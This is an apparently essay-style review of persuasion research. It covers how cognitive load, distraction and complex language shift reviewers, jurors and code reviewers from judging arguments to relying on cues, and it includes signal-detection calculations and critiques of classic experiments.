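# Cognitive Load, Distraction and the Acceptance of Complex Persuasive Messages

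## Two ways of judging a message

Social psychologists define persuasion as a change of attitude that results from a message. People may weigh the arguments and find them good, or they may go by something easier to see, such as the length of the message, the number of points in it or the sender's standing. Which they do depends largely on their interest, attention and knowledge. Two theories that took shape around 1980, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, made this idea testable. Even Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argue for a single process in which such cues and arguments both serve as evidence, credit the two theories with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day.

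For example, a code reviewer must approve or reject a colleague's change before it goes into their company's software. The colleague says the change removes a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program happen to run in an unlucky order. To check this, the reviewer would have to trace the possible orders and see whether the fault can still occur, but she approves the change without doing so.

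Perhaps she does not care, because the software is minor, a second colleague will also check the change, and nobody will hold her to her verdict. Perhaps she does care, but has nine other changes to review before lunch while messages keep arriving. Or she may have a free afternoon and a strong wish to get it right, but has never learned how concurrent programs work. Someone who saw only the approval could not tell these cases apart, yet they call for different remedies. Warning her about the consequences would not teach her how concurrent programs work, nor would a quiet room make her care. Jurors, journal referees and people who rate the answers of AI systems are in much the same position, since each must accept or reject someone else's claim, and "reviewer" will mean any of them.

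Elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to the arguments in a message. Cognitive load is the demand on her attention and working memory (the small store that holds what she is currently thinking about) while she judges the message. Distraction is load from a second task or event unrelated to the message, like the messages arriving before lunch. Message complexity is load from the message itself, caused by technical language, dense structure or a long chain of reasoning. Missing knowledge increases load but is separate from it. For example, a ten-line explanation of a race condition is easy for a specialist to follow but hard for most other people.

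Argument quality is how convincing a message's arguments are to people who think about them carefully. A cue is a feature that can sway people's judgment even if they don't assess the arguments. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts that a claim is true in the setting where people use it. For example, if a team's careful engineers write long explanations and its careless ones write a single line, length is a fairly valid cue. Length is no longer a valid cue if the team adopts a template that pads every explanation to a page.

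### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s psychologists had run many persuasion experiments but had found few general rules. An expert source, for example, raised agreement in some studies, made no difference in others and lowered it in a few. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed sorting the findings by how people had arrived at their attitudes. They assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but differ in how much thought they are willing or able to give an issue. The amount of thought forms a continuum, from none to scrutinizing every argument and fully integrating it with existing beliefs.

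Where a person falls on the continuum depends on her motivation and ability. Motivation covers her conscious intentions and goals, and is higher when the topic affects her directly or when she enjoys thinking. Ability depends on things she doesn't choose, such as whether she can understand the message, whether something in the room distracts her, and how much she knows about the topic. At the high end of the continuum, people take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, where the merits of the arguments persuade them. At the low end, they take the peripheral route, where a cue persuades them by giving the position a pleasant association or by letting them quickly infer that it is probably right.

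A person can put effort into judging a message without elaborating on it. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students in an exam. One has studied, and relates each question to what he knows of the subject. The other has not, and works out his answers from rules about tests, for instance that "a" is seldom correct or that "c" has already come up twice. The unprepared student may think quite hard, but not about the subject. Likewise, a code reviewer who spends an hour looking up the author's past work has put in effort without elaborating.

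The postulate that matters most for reviewers is that cues become relatively more important in persuasion as motivation or ability to process the arguments falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny rises. Central-route persuasion needs both motivation and ability, so losing either is enough to push a person towards cues. Someone who very much wants to judge the arguments but cannot will do whatever thinking she can and, as Petty and Cacioppo put it, "may be forced to rely on shortcut inferences about message validity". The programmer with the free afternoon is in this position, and so is a conscientious juror listening to two experts dispute a DNA mixture. Raising the stakes for either of them would only add motivation, which they already have. Petty and Cacioppo add that if such people later gain the ability while they still care, the arguments may yet persuade them. Until then their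 attitude rests on the cue, and according to the model such attitudes fade sooner, give way more easily to counter-persuasion and predict behaviour less well.

The model does not allow a fixed list of cues and a fixed list of arguments, because the same variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much and in what direction people think. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows a couple on horseback in the mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may read the twenty statements as arguments and weigh them. A teenager who does not smoke may notice only that there are many of them and briefly think better of the brand. For teenagers who smoke and want to look rugged, the mountains are relevant information about the product, whereas an older non-smoker may simply find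 them pretty. The length of the list could also change how much people think, by putting some readers off or persuading others that the matter deserves attention. A feature's role therefore depends on who is reading and in what state, and a researcher who calls something a cue has to show that it works without any scrutiny of the arguments.

### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken independently arrived at a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people try to understand the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply simple rules learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right, that consensus implies correctness, that one's own group is trustworthy, or that longer arguments are stronger. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) treats these rules as ordinary stored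 knowledge. People use a rule only if they have learned it, something brings it to mind, and they consider it reliable in the case at hand. They need not be aware that they are using it.

The experiment that launched the model varied motivation but not ability. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, recruited 207 students at the University of Massachusetts and gave them a transcript of an interview with a university administrator. He either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for changing the university to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different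 topic were more persuaded when the administrator was likable, and the number of arguments made no difference.

The design is awkward because it uses the number of arguments to represent content, while Chaiken and Ledgerwood list that number among the cues. A student who merely counted would also have preferred six. The other results are evidence against this explanation. The students with little at stake had the most reason to count, yet they paid no attention to the number, while the involved students remembered more of the arguments and reported more thoughts about the issue. A second experiment set the two influences against each other by pairing five arguments with a disliked speaker and one argument with a liked speaker. Uninvolved people clearly favoured the liked speaker. Involved people leaned only slightly towards the five arguments, so the evidence is weaker for motivated people.

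The heuristic-systematic model extends the idea of a continuum by explaining when people stop thinking. Its least-effort principle is that people prefer the mode that takes less effort, other things being equal. Its sufficiency principle is that they also want a certain level of confidence in their judgment, and will work until their actual confidence reaches it. Suppose the code reviewer wants to be 80 per cent sure before she approves a change. (The figures are invented, and the theory does not require people to think in percentages.) If the author is a respected colleague, that alone might make her 85 per cent sure, so she stops there. If the author is new, his name might make her only 50 per cent sure, and she has to read the code to make up the difference. She would also have to read it if the author were respected but the software ran a hospital ward and she wanted to be 95 per cent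 sure. People therefore scrutinise a message more when something lowers their actual confidence or raises their desired confidence, provided they have the capacity to do so.

In 1991 Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the principle by varying the importance of the task and whether the message's content conflicted with the cue. People given an important task thought systematically in every condition, while those given an unimportant one did so only when there was a conflict and otherwise relied on heuristics. The conflict undermines the confidence that the cue had supplied, so even an indifferent reader begins to examine the content. But a reviewer must take in enough of the content to notice the conflict, and load makes that less likely.

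Load does not fit easily into this account, because it leaves the gap between actual and desired confidence unchanged while removing the means of closing it. The overloaded reviewer may then settle for less confidence than she wanted, look for further cues, or postpone the decision if her job allows it. The principle alone does not determine which she will do.

### Where the models differ

In both models, cues matter more as elaboration falls, and this shared claim is the two-route account. The models differ on whether cues still matter when people think hard. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the elaboration likelihood model treats the two routes as mutually exclusive, while their heuristic-systematic model lets both modes operate at once. That overstates the contrast a little, since under Petty and Cacioppo's postulate cues become *relatively* less important as scrutiny increases, which leaves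 room for some influence. Still, the heuristic-systematic model makes more specific predictions about the overlap, and Chaiken and Maheswaran tested them in 1994 with a fictitious answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a product description taken either from *Consumer Reports* or from a Kmart leaflet, with arguments that were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some believed their opinion would carry a lot of weight and the machine would be sold in their area, while others believed single opinions were unimportant and it would be sold elsewhere.

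People who thought that their opinion hardly counted followed the source whatever the description contained. Among those who thought it mattered, people went by the arguments alone when source and content conflicted, as when *Consumer Reports* offered weak arguments. When the two agreed, both contributed to the final attitude. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced how people thought about them, and those who believed they were reading *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed evidence. A technical claim that a diligent reviewer can only half follow is ambiguous to her in the same way, and her careful thought about it may end up as an elaborate endorsement of the source. Petty and Cacioppo's model also allows for this effect, which they call biased elaboration, so it does not distinguish the models.

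The models also differ on motives. Petty and Cacioppo start from the wish to be correct and let other influences bias the thinking. Chaiken and her colleagues eventually added two separate motives, the wish to defend a position one already holds and the wish to make a good impression on others. Either can determine which rule a person uses. A reviewer whose own work is waiting for a change might apply the rule that experts know best if the author is senior, and the rule that long explanations are thorough if the author is not. The models also differ somewhat on what a cue does. In the heuristic-systematic model it calls up a learned rule, whereas Petty and Cacioppo also include feelings that attach to a position without any inference.

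People who have only a cue to go on can still judge how reliable it is, if they care enough about the issue. In 1998, Darke and colleagues told students that 80 per cent of their fellow students supported, or opposed, compulsory final exams, and gave them no arguments either way. Some were told that the figure came from a poll of ten people, others that it came from a poll of 1,000. Students whom the policy would not affect were equally swayed by both polls, but those who would have to sit the exams gave more weight to the larger one. A motivated reviewer who lacks knowledge may be able to make the same kind of judgement, but these students could give the question their full attention, which an overloaded reviewer cannot do.

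### Crossing arguments with load

The standard test of whether load reduces scrutiny crosses load with argument quality, because it is not enough to check whether people under load agree more. Researchers write arguments for one position, ask a separate group to think about them carefully, and keep a strong set that prompts favourable thoughts and a weak set that prompts objections. New participants then receive one of the sets, with or without a load.

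Suppose that undisturbed participants rate their agreement at 7 on a nine-point scale after strong arguments and at 3 after weak ones. If load reduces scrutiny of both sets equally, people will miss merits in the strong arguments and flaws in the weak ones, and the ratings might move to 5.5 and 4.5. Average agreement would stay at 5, but the gap would shrink from 4 points to 1, which would indicate reduced elaboration. If both ratings instead rose by a point, the gap would stay the same, and the load may have acted as a cue, perhaps because the second task was pleasant. Adding a cue to the design, such as an expert or inexpert source, tests the rest of the two-route account: under load, the gap between sources should widen as the gap between arguments narrows. Petty, Wells and Brock used distraction as the load in their 1976 experiments, and later attempts to replicate predictions of this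 kind have had mixed success.

The design can show that people have stopped examining a message closely, but it is less informative about what they would have noticed if they had kept doing so. "Strong" means only that the arguments impressed the pretest group, and Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that experimenters sometimes have to fabricate information to get a strong set. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, objected that the usual strong and weak sets differ both in argument strength, roughly how believable it is that the proposal will have a given effect, and in argument valence, roughly how much people would like that effect. Someone may prefer the "strong" set merely because it describes more appealing effects. A wide gap between responses to the two sets is therefore weak evidence that a person can tell good reasoning from bad,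 and no evidence that she can tell true claims from false ones.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

A reviewer can make two kinds of error about truth: accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Chaiken remarked in 1980 that relying too much on simple rules may increase both, because people accept conclusions they would have rejected on a closer look and reject others they would have accepted. With signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, researchers can count the two kinds of error separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list jury verdicts and factory inspection among its uses.

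Let H be the share of true claims that a reviewer accepts and F the share of false claims that she accepts. Suppose that every claim gives her some impression of soundness, and that she accepts the claim if this impression is stronger than some threshold. Impressions of false claims vary around one average, and impressions of true claims vary around a higher one. Discrimination, d', is the distance between these averages in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between them. It is negative if she leans towards accepting claims and positive if she leans towards rejecting them.

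Both follow from H and F. Write z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.2) = −0.84. Put the average for false claims at 0 and the threshold at k. A share F of false claims lies above k, so k = −z(F). A share H of true claims lies above k as well, and their average is d', so d' − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives the formula that students find in course notes such as those of the University of Birmingham:

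d' = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint lies at d'/2, and subtracting it from k gives

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a company has three reviewers. One is not under load, reads the code, and accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. The other two are too busy to read any code, so each relies on a cue. One approves any change whose explanation is longer than half a page, as are the explanations for 90 per cent of the company's true claims and 60 per cent of its false ones. The other approves only changes by people she has worked with, who made 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones.

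| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloaded, reads the code | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Loaded, goes by length | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Loaded, goes by familiar names | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |

Load has reduced both busy reviewers' discrimination by about half, and almost equally, but it has made one credulous and the other suspicious. Out of 100 claims, half of them true, the credulous reviewer accepts 75, of which 30 are false. The suspicious one accepts 40, of which 10 are false, and rejects 20 true claims. So even if load makes people rely on cues, as predicted, whether they accept more claims depends on the cue and on how many of the claims carry it.

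The example also quantifies cue validity, because a reviewer who judges only by length can separate true claims from false ones only as well as length does. If authors learn that she prefers long explanations and pad theirs so that 85 per cent of the false claims pass the half-page mark, her d' drops to about 0.25, although she judges them the same way as before.

Telling the credulous reviewer to be stricter would not improve her discrimination either. If she raised her threshold until her c matched that of her suspicious colleague, she would accept about 59 per cent of true claims and 21 per cent of false ones, almost exactly as her colleague does. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work by Thomas and Hogue that fits this pattern, in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. They also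 report that factory inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their bias changes. Remedies designed for a change in bias would fail if the inspectors were really losing their ability to see the faults.

The percentage of correct verdicts does not show any of this. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 claims are true, as they might be in a competent team. The unloaded reviewer then gets 89 right, the credulous one 85 and the suspicious one 62. The credulous reviewer scores nearly as well as the unloaded one, who reads the code, and will do so until the share of false claims rises.

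Separating d' from c assumes that impressions of true and false claims both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful and point out that yes-or-no verdicts cannot test it. If the spreads differ, d' will change when only the reviewer's bias has changed. Researchers can test for equal spread by asking for graded answers, from "certainly false" to "certainly true", but most courts, journals and code-review tools do not collect them.

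## What distraction does to a listener's thoughts

In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby had students listen to a professor denouncing college fraternities. Some watched an ordinary film of the speech. Others heard the same words while watching *Day of the Painter*, an amusing but unrelated short film. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, report that the students who saw the unrelated film were easier to persuade.

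Festinger and Maccoby thought the painter film had kept students from arguing back. A fraternity member who hears an attack on fraternities usually answers it in his head with counterarguments, which are thoughts against the message that a receiver produces while judging it. Disputing a speech takes more attention than following it, so a light distraction could leave him able to follow the speech but not to dispute it.

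Festinger and Maccoby inferred the counterarguing without measuring it, so other explanations also fit the result. The film was funny, and enjoying it may have made the students view the message more favorably. The film also replaced the professor on the screen. Stiff and Mongeau describe work by Chaiken and Eagly in which likable speakers persuaded people best on video, while unlikable ones did better in audio or print. Fraternity members may have found a professor attacking fraternities more persuasive when they could only hear the speech.

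Osterhouse and Brock addressed some of these doubts in 1970. They used flashing lights as the distraction, which are not very entertaining, and counted the counterarguments students produced against a message they disagreed with. Distracted students produced fewer counterarguments and changed their attitudes more. This is better evidence, but the order of events is still uncertain. If people list their thoughts after the message, those already persuaded for another reason will have fewer objections to list.

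### Lost objections or lost content

William McGuire, a psychologist who analysed persuasion as a series of steps, expected distraction to make a message less persuasive by making it harder to follow, because people cannot yield to arguments they have not understood. Two studies from 1968, by Haaland and Venkatesan and by Vohs and Garrett, supported him, finding that distracted people remembered less of the message and accepted less of it.

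Regan and Cheng suggested in 1973 that both sides could be right about different messages. In their experiments, distraction lowered acceptance of messages that were long and difficult but sound, and raised acceptance of simple, unconvincing ones. But these messages differed in several ways at once. Distracted listeners have more to miss in a long message, and they lose more of a difficult one because it takes more attention to follow. A sound message would have prompted favourable thoughts, which distraction may have prevented. Any of these differences could have produced the reversal, and the experiments did not separate them.

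In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock separated argument quality from the conclusion by writing strong and weak arguments for the same position. Students listened to a message about tuition fees at their university while recording which quarter of a screen an X flashed in. The X either never appeared or appeared about 4, 12 or 20 times a minute. In the first experiment, 132 students heard arguments for raising tuition, which they opposed. In the second, 54 students heard arguments for cutting it. Greater distraction increased agreement with the weak arguments and reduced agreement with the strong ones.

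Petty and his colleagues concluded that distraction disrupts whatever thoughts a message would otherwise provoke. It therefore increases agreement with weak arguments, which provoke objections, and reduces agreement with strong ones, which provoke favourable thoughts. On this view, Festinger and Maccoby found only an increase in agreement because their students would otherwise have thought mostly of objections.

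Stiff and Mongeau instead summarise the result as showing that distraction made the message students disagreed with more persuasive and the one they agreed with less persuasive. This leaves out the more informative comparison between strong and weak arguments for the same position. Students who wanted lower fees also became readier to accept bad arguments for lower fees when they were distracted by the X. Stiff and Mongeau also criticise the theory because distraction did not increase favourable thoughts or counterarguments, but the theory predicts a decrease in both.

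### The effort explanation

Baron, Baron and Miller offered another explanation in a 1973 review, based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. A listener who chooses to keep following a disagreeable speech while something else competes for her attention has to make an effort. Her knowledge that she worked hard to hear the speech conflicts with the thought that it was rubbish, and she can ease the discomfort by deciding that it had some merit. This effort justification would explain, without reference to counterarguments, why distracted students agreed more in 1964 and 1970.

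Effort justification predicts that distraction should raise agreement whatever the quality of the arguments, since watching for an X takes as much effort during a good speech as during a bad one. It therefore does not easily explain why distraction lowers agreement with strong arguments. A defender could combine it with McGuire's account. Effort might raise agreement with both versions, while missing some of the content lowers agreement with only the strong version, because the weak version has few persuasive points to miss. Ruling out this combination requires evidence that distracted people took in the arguments.

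The effort people put into forming an attitude may also affect how firmly they hold it. In an Ohio State University project, *Implications of Effort Put into Forming an Attitude*, participants read an article about a policy, some of them while monitoring a string of letters over headphones, and then read an article that took the opposite view. Monitoring the letters made no significant difference to how far the opposing article changed participants' beliefs, but people who felt they had put in more effort resisted that article more. Since the experimenters only measured felt effort, these people may have differed in other ways, such as interest in the policy.

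The 1976 experiments were small. The first divided 132 students among two messages and four rates, making eight groups of about 16. If ratings on a nine-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two such groups is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way. The theory concerns how the gap between strong and weak arguments changes from one rate to another, and that change is uncertain by about 1.9 points. A gap that shrank from 4 points to 1 would still stand out, but one that shrank from 4 to 2.5 could easily be noise. Analyzing all four rates together reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The groups in the second experiment were smaller still. The lists of thoughts, which are the direct evidence for thought disruption, gave only marginal results, so most of the support for the theory comes from the attitude ratings.

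Textbooks tend to describe the results more confidently. In the caption to Macmillan's figure *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, high distraction in the second experiment switches people to the peripheral route, where cues persuade them. The caption's "high distraction" was the experimenters' medium rate. Because Petty and his colleagues did not vary a cue, such as the speaker's expertise, they could show that arguments mattered less under distraction but not that cues took their place.

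### How much distraction

Festinger and Maccoby's explanation applies only while the listener can still follow the message. In the earlier invented example, load moved the ratings after strong and weak arguments from 7 and 3 to 5.5 and 4.5. Suppose that students who have heard nothing about the proposal rate it at 4. Undistracted listeners see the flaws in the weak arguments and rate the proposal at 3, lower than if they had heard nothing. Moderately distracted listeners rate it at 4.5 after the same arguments, because they notice that the speaker has reasons but not what is wrong with them. If the distraction is so heavy that listeners hear almost nothing, both ratings should end up near 4. As distraction increases, agreement after the weak arguments therefore rises and then falls, while agreement after the strong ones falls throughout.

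In an experiment from the 1960s, participants heard the same talk with either no slides or irrelevant slides that were moderately or strongly distracting. Listeners who saw moderately distracting slides agreed with the talk more than those who saw no slides, and more than those who saw one of the two strongly distracting sets. The undistracted listeners were also more suspicious that the speaker meant to persuade them, which is one reason a little distraction might help a speaker.

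Distraction can keep people from thinking about a message or from taking it in at all. Either way, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments closes, so researchers also need to measure comprehension or memory to tell which happened. The remedies differ too. A juror who followed an expert's testimony but was too distracted to question it could do so later, in the jury room. If construction noise drowned out half of it, she would need to hear it again.

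### What the averages conceal

In 1986 Buller, a communication researcher at Texas Tech University, combined 38 studies and found he had to separate two kinds of distraction. One came from outside the message, like the lights and the X. The other came from the speaker's own behaviour, such as using intense language or standing too close.

Outside distraction generally reduced attitude change by reducing comprehension. Buller found little support for the counterarguing explanation, though he doubted that the measures of counterarguing had tested it fairly. He described the overall effect of outside distraction as "moderate at best". Stiff and Mongeau report that distraction was more strongly related to poor comprehension than to a lack of counterarguments, and conclude that it affects attitudes mainly through comprehension. They note that only substantial distraction harms comprehension enough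 to matter.

When the speaker was the distraction, its effect on attitudes depended on the speaker's credibility. According to Stiff and Mongeau, the average correlation between this kind of distraction and attitude change was 0.15 when the source was highly credible and −0.10 when it was not. A correlation of 0.15 is small. If half of all listeners count as persuaded, it means that about 57 in 100 distracted listeners were persuaded, compared with 43 in 100 of the others. The correlations with counterarguing (0.00) and recall (−0.02) were near zero, so distracted listeners seem to have taken in and disputed about as much as the others. Strictly, this is not distraction as defined here, because the speaker is part of the message's setting and listeners have no second task. It resembles drawing attention to a cue. Stiff recalls a computer engineer who blinked so much on the witness stand that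 the jurors attended to his blinking instead of what he said about his technology.

Buller's average for outside distraction is hard to interpret, because the 1976 results imply that distraction lowers agreement with strong arguments and raises agreement with weak ones. In the invented example, distraction removed most of the difference in agreement between good and bad arguments, but average agreement stayed at 5, so a meta-analysis that recorded only the average would show no effect. If more of the pooled studies had used strong messages than weak ones, the meta-analysis would show that distraction reduces persuasion. Both theories also predict lower agreement with a sound message, one because people lose favourable thoughts and the other because they lose content.

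Stiff and Mongeau cite a 2012 study by Jeong and Hwang in which media multitasking, such as checking a phone while watching television, reduced both comprehension and counterarguing. The same researchers pooled 49 studies in *Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* (2016) and found that multitasking impaired cognitive outcomes, such as comprehension and memory, but had positive effects on attitudes and other outcomes related to persuasion. The cognitive impairment was greater when people had less control over the media and when the tasks were unrelated or physically far apart.

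On this evidence, the same interruption would disrupt a juror more than a code reviewer, because the reviewer can scroll back to find her place but the juror cannot replay a witness's testimony.

Beuckels, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Media Multitasking*, surveyed 281 articles published before September 2020 and cited a second meta-analysis, by Segijn and Eisend, of 29 datasets on how advertising affects people who are multitasking. If people remember less of a message but like it more, as Jeong and Hwang's results suggest, distraction has presumably suppressed some of their objections. That supports Festinger and Maccoby more than Buller's average did. But much of this work concerns advertising. Advertisements often contain little argument, and viewers expect them to exaggerate, so the lost objections may well outweigh the lost favourable thoughts. We can't safely expect the same rise in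 agreement when a busy referee reads a sound paper.

Interruptions may work differently from other distractions because the message stops and then resumes. In five experiments that Stiff and Mongeau describe, Kupor and Tormala interrupted persuasive messages, for instance by having someone come in and ask for directions or by pausing a video as if it were loading. People then had more favourable thoughts about the message and stronger intentions to act on it. Kupor and Tormala attributed this to curiosity about what was coming. Stiff and Mongeau point out that the interruptions may also have cut short people's counterarguments, and the results fit either explanation.

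### More time for distracted readers

*Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication* (Albarracin and Wyer, 2001) gives a more detailed picture of what distracted people can and cannot do. In its first experiment, 83 students read a newsletter in favour of compulsory comprehensive exams. The strong version argued, for instance, that graduates' starting salaries would rise, and the weak version that anxiety about the exams would improve performance. To put them in a good or a bad mood, the students had first written to a friend about an experience that made them happy or angry, and drunk either Coke or bitter tonic water. Some read to the quiet background noise of a coffee shop. Others also heard a loud recorded conversation between a man and a woman getting acquainted. Everyone had five minutes and was told to read the newsletter only once, so that distracted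 readers could not compensate by rereading.

Albarracin and Wyer did more than ask whether the students agreed. For each consequence of the exams they asked how likely it was, b, and how desirable it was, e. In a standard theory of attitudes by Fishbein and Ajzen, a person's attitude towards an action is the sum of these products over all the consequences she considers:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

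A student who thinks a salary rise quite likely (8 out of 10) and very welcome (+4 on a scale from −5 to +5) adds 32 to her total, while one who finds it equally welcome but unlikely (2 out of 10) adds only 8.

Distraction barely changed the likelihood ratings. With or without the conversation, students who had read the strong version rated its consequences about 2.1 points more likely than readers of the weak version rated theirs. Readers of the strong version had taken in the content and were not just rating the consequences listed in the questionnaire on the spot. They found a consequence more likely if their newsletter had mentioned it than if it had not, by 1.2 points when undistracted and 1.4 when distracted. Distraction did impair the overall attitude. Among undistracted readers, the products of likelihood and desirability explained 6 per cent more of the variation in attitudes than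 the separate ratings did, but among distracted readers they explained almost nothing extra. Albarracin and Wyer conclude that distracted people can judge the claims one at a time but fail to combine them.

This counts against the mixture of effort justification and lost content, at least for distraction of this strength. It also does not fit Festinger and Maccoby's explanation, because if the conversation had kept readers from refuting the newsletter's claims, they should have believed the claims more, and they did not. A similarly distracted code reviewer might notice that a change adds a lock, that the lock slows a common operation and that the fault it prevents is rare, but still approve the change because she never considered these facts together.

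Albarracin and Wyer repeated the experiment with 164 new students and ten minutes of reading time. The table shows how much difference argument quality and mood made in the two experiments.

| Difference | 5 min, undistracted | 5 min, distracted | 10 min, undistracted | 10 min, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude (−5 to +5), strong minus weak arguments | 2.61 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Intention to vote for the exams (0 to 10), strong minus weak | 3.91 | 1.77 | 3.16 | 2.05 |
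| Share who voted for the exams, strong minus weak | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Attitude (−5 to +5), happy minus angry mood | −0.73 | 1.79 | −0.28 | 1.16 |

When readers had ten minutes instead of five, distraction no longer significantly reduced the effect of argument quality, and Albarracin and Wyer conclude that the extra time eliminated this effect of distraction. But the effect of argument quality on attitudes rose only from 0.62 to 1.10 among distracted readers, while it fell from 2.61 to 1.05 among undistracted readers. Most of the convergence therefore came from undistracted readers becoming less responsive to argument quality. They seem to have used the extra minutes to draw on their own beliefs about exams, and the consequences that students most often thought of unprompted were all bad, such as more work. Argument quality still had a smaller effect on the intentions and votes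 of distracted readers, although neither difference was statistically reliable. The difference in votes had not been reliable with five minutes either. The five-minute and ten-minute conditions were also separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

The mood results show a cue that gains influence under distraction, which the 1976 experiments lacked. With five minutes, distracted students in a good mood liked the exams 1.79 points more than distracted students in a bad mood, while mood made no such difference among undistracted students. The paper's abstract states that extra time decreased the influence of mood, but its results section describes the effects of mood as unaltered. With ten minutes, the gap among distracted students shrank from 1.79 to 1.16, but mood still had significantly more influence on them than on undistracted students. The extra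 time let distracted students make some use of the arguments, but they still judged the exams partly by their mood.

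## Messages too hard to follow

Programmers don't overload a code reviewer with other changes to get one approved, but they can choose how complex to make their explanation of a change. A programmer can write that one part of the program must finish saving a value before another part reads it, or can write about acquire-release semantics and happens-before edges. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the technical one takes much longer to check for anyone who doesn't use those terms every day.

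Unlike a flashing light, a difficult text also gives readers something to explain. They may conclude that the subject is deep, that the author is learned, writes badly or has something to hide, or that they lack the training to follow it. Some of these conclusions make the author's claim more believable and others less. Complexity can therefore both add to cognitive load and act as a cue. Making a message harder usually changes both the load and the cue, and sometimes other things too, as in Regan and Cheng's experiments.

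### A cancer case and two experts

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, examined what jurors do when they try to be fair but cannot follow the evidence. They paid 54 people from the Princeton area, aged 22 to 75, to watch an hour-long video of a civil trial. The plaintiff blamed his cancer on exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The defence admitted the exposure, so the verdict depended on whether PCBs had caused the cancer. All the evidence on this question came from two professors, a biochemist for the plaintiff and an epidemiologist for the defence.

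The experimenters varied only the biochemist's language and credentials. In the simple version, he said that PCBs caused liver disease and diseases of the immune system. In the complex version, he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The two versions were almost equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. The biochemist had either strong credentials (degrees from prestigious universities, a post at another, 45 peer-reviewed articles on cancer) or modest ones (degrees from obscure institutions, a post at a large state university, far fewer articles). The epidemiologist always had strong credentials and spoke technically. The jurors gave their verdicts individually, without deliberating.

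| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors | Voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, strong credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex testimony, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Simple testimony, strong credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Simple testimony, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Credentials made a large difference when the biochemist was hard to follow. When he spoke plainly, he did somewhat better with the modest credentials, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

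The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look because there were so few jurors. The percentages for complex testimony correspond to 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and if three of those 11 had voted the other way, the gap would have almost disappeared. Cooper and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the gap, meaning that chance would produce one as large only once in a thousand experiments, but repeating their test on these counts gives about 0.18. The claim that credentials mattered more with complex testimony than with simple has better support. The same counts give about 0.035 for it, although they report a value below 0.01. The probability estimates carry more information than yes-or-no votes, and they support that claim more strongly.

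The 54 jurors were also not fully independent of one another. They watched in 19 sessions of two to eight people, and everyone in a session saw the same version. Fourteen of the jurors came from a retirement community. Jurors who sat together may have had similar views before the video began.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors relied mainly on content when the testimony was simple, but they never varied the quality of the content, so they could not show that arguments lost influence when the testimony was complex, only that credentials gained it. Jurors remembered the complex version as well as the simple one, averaging about seven of ten true-or-false questions right. Those who heard the complex version may have resembled Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers, who took in each claim but did not combine the claims.

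Reliance on credentials also doesn't explain the most striking number in the table. When the biochemist had strong credentials and spoke technically, jurors were almost certain he was right, even though the epidemiologist was just as eminent and just as technical, and the jurors rated the two as similarly qualified. They were also much surer than jurors who heard the same eminent biochemist speak plainly. Cooper and colleagues suggest that impressive language and impressive credentials may convince people more together than either does alone, which would make the jargon itself a cue.

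In a press release the year before from the US science agency that funded the work (NSF, 1995), research team member Joan Hall described the most effective expert as one with strong credentials who used simple language. In the published experiment, however, that combination persuaded fewer jurors than strong credentials with jargon. The release covered several studies, so Hall may have had another one in mind.

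### Other tests

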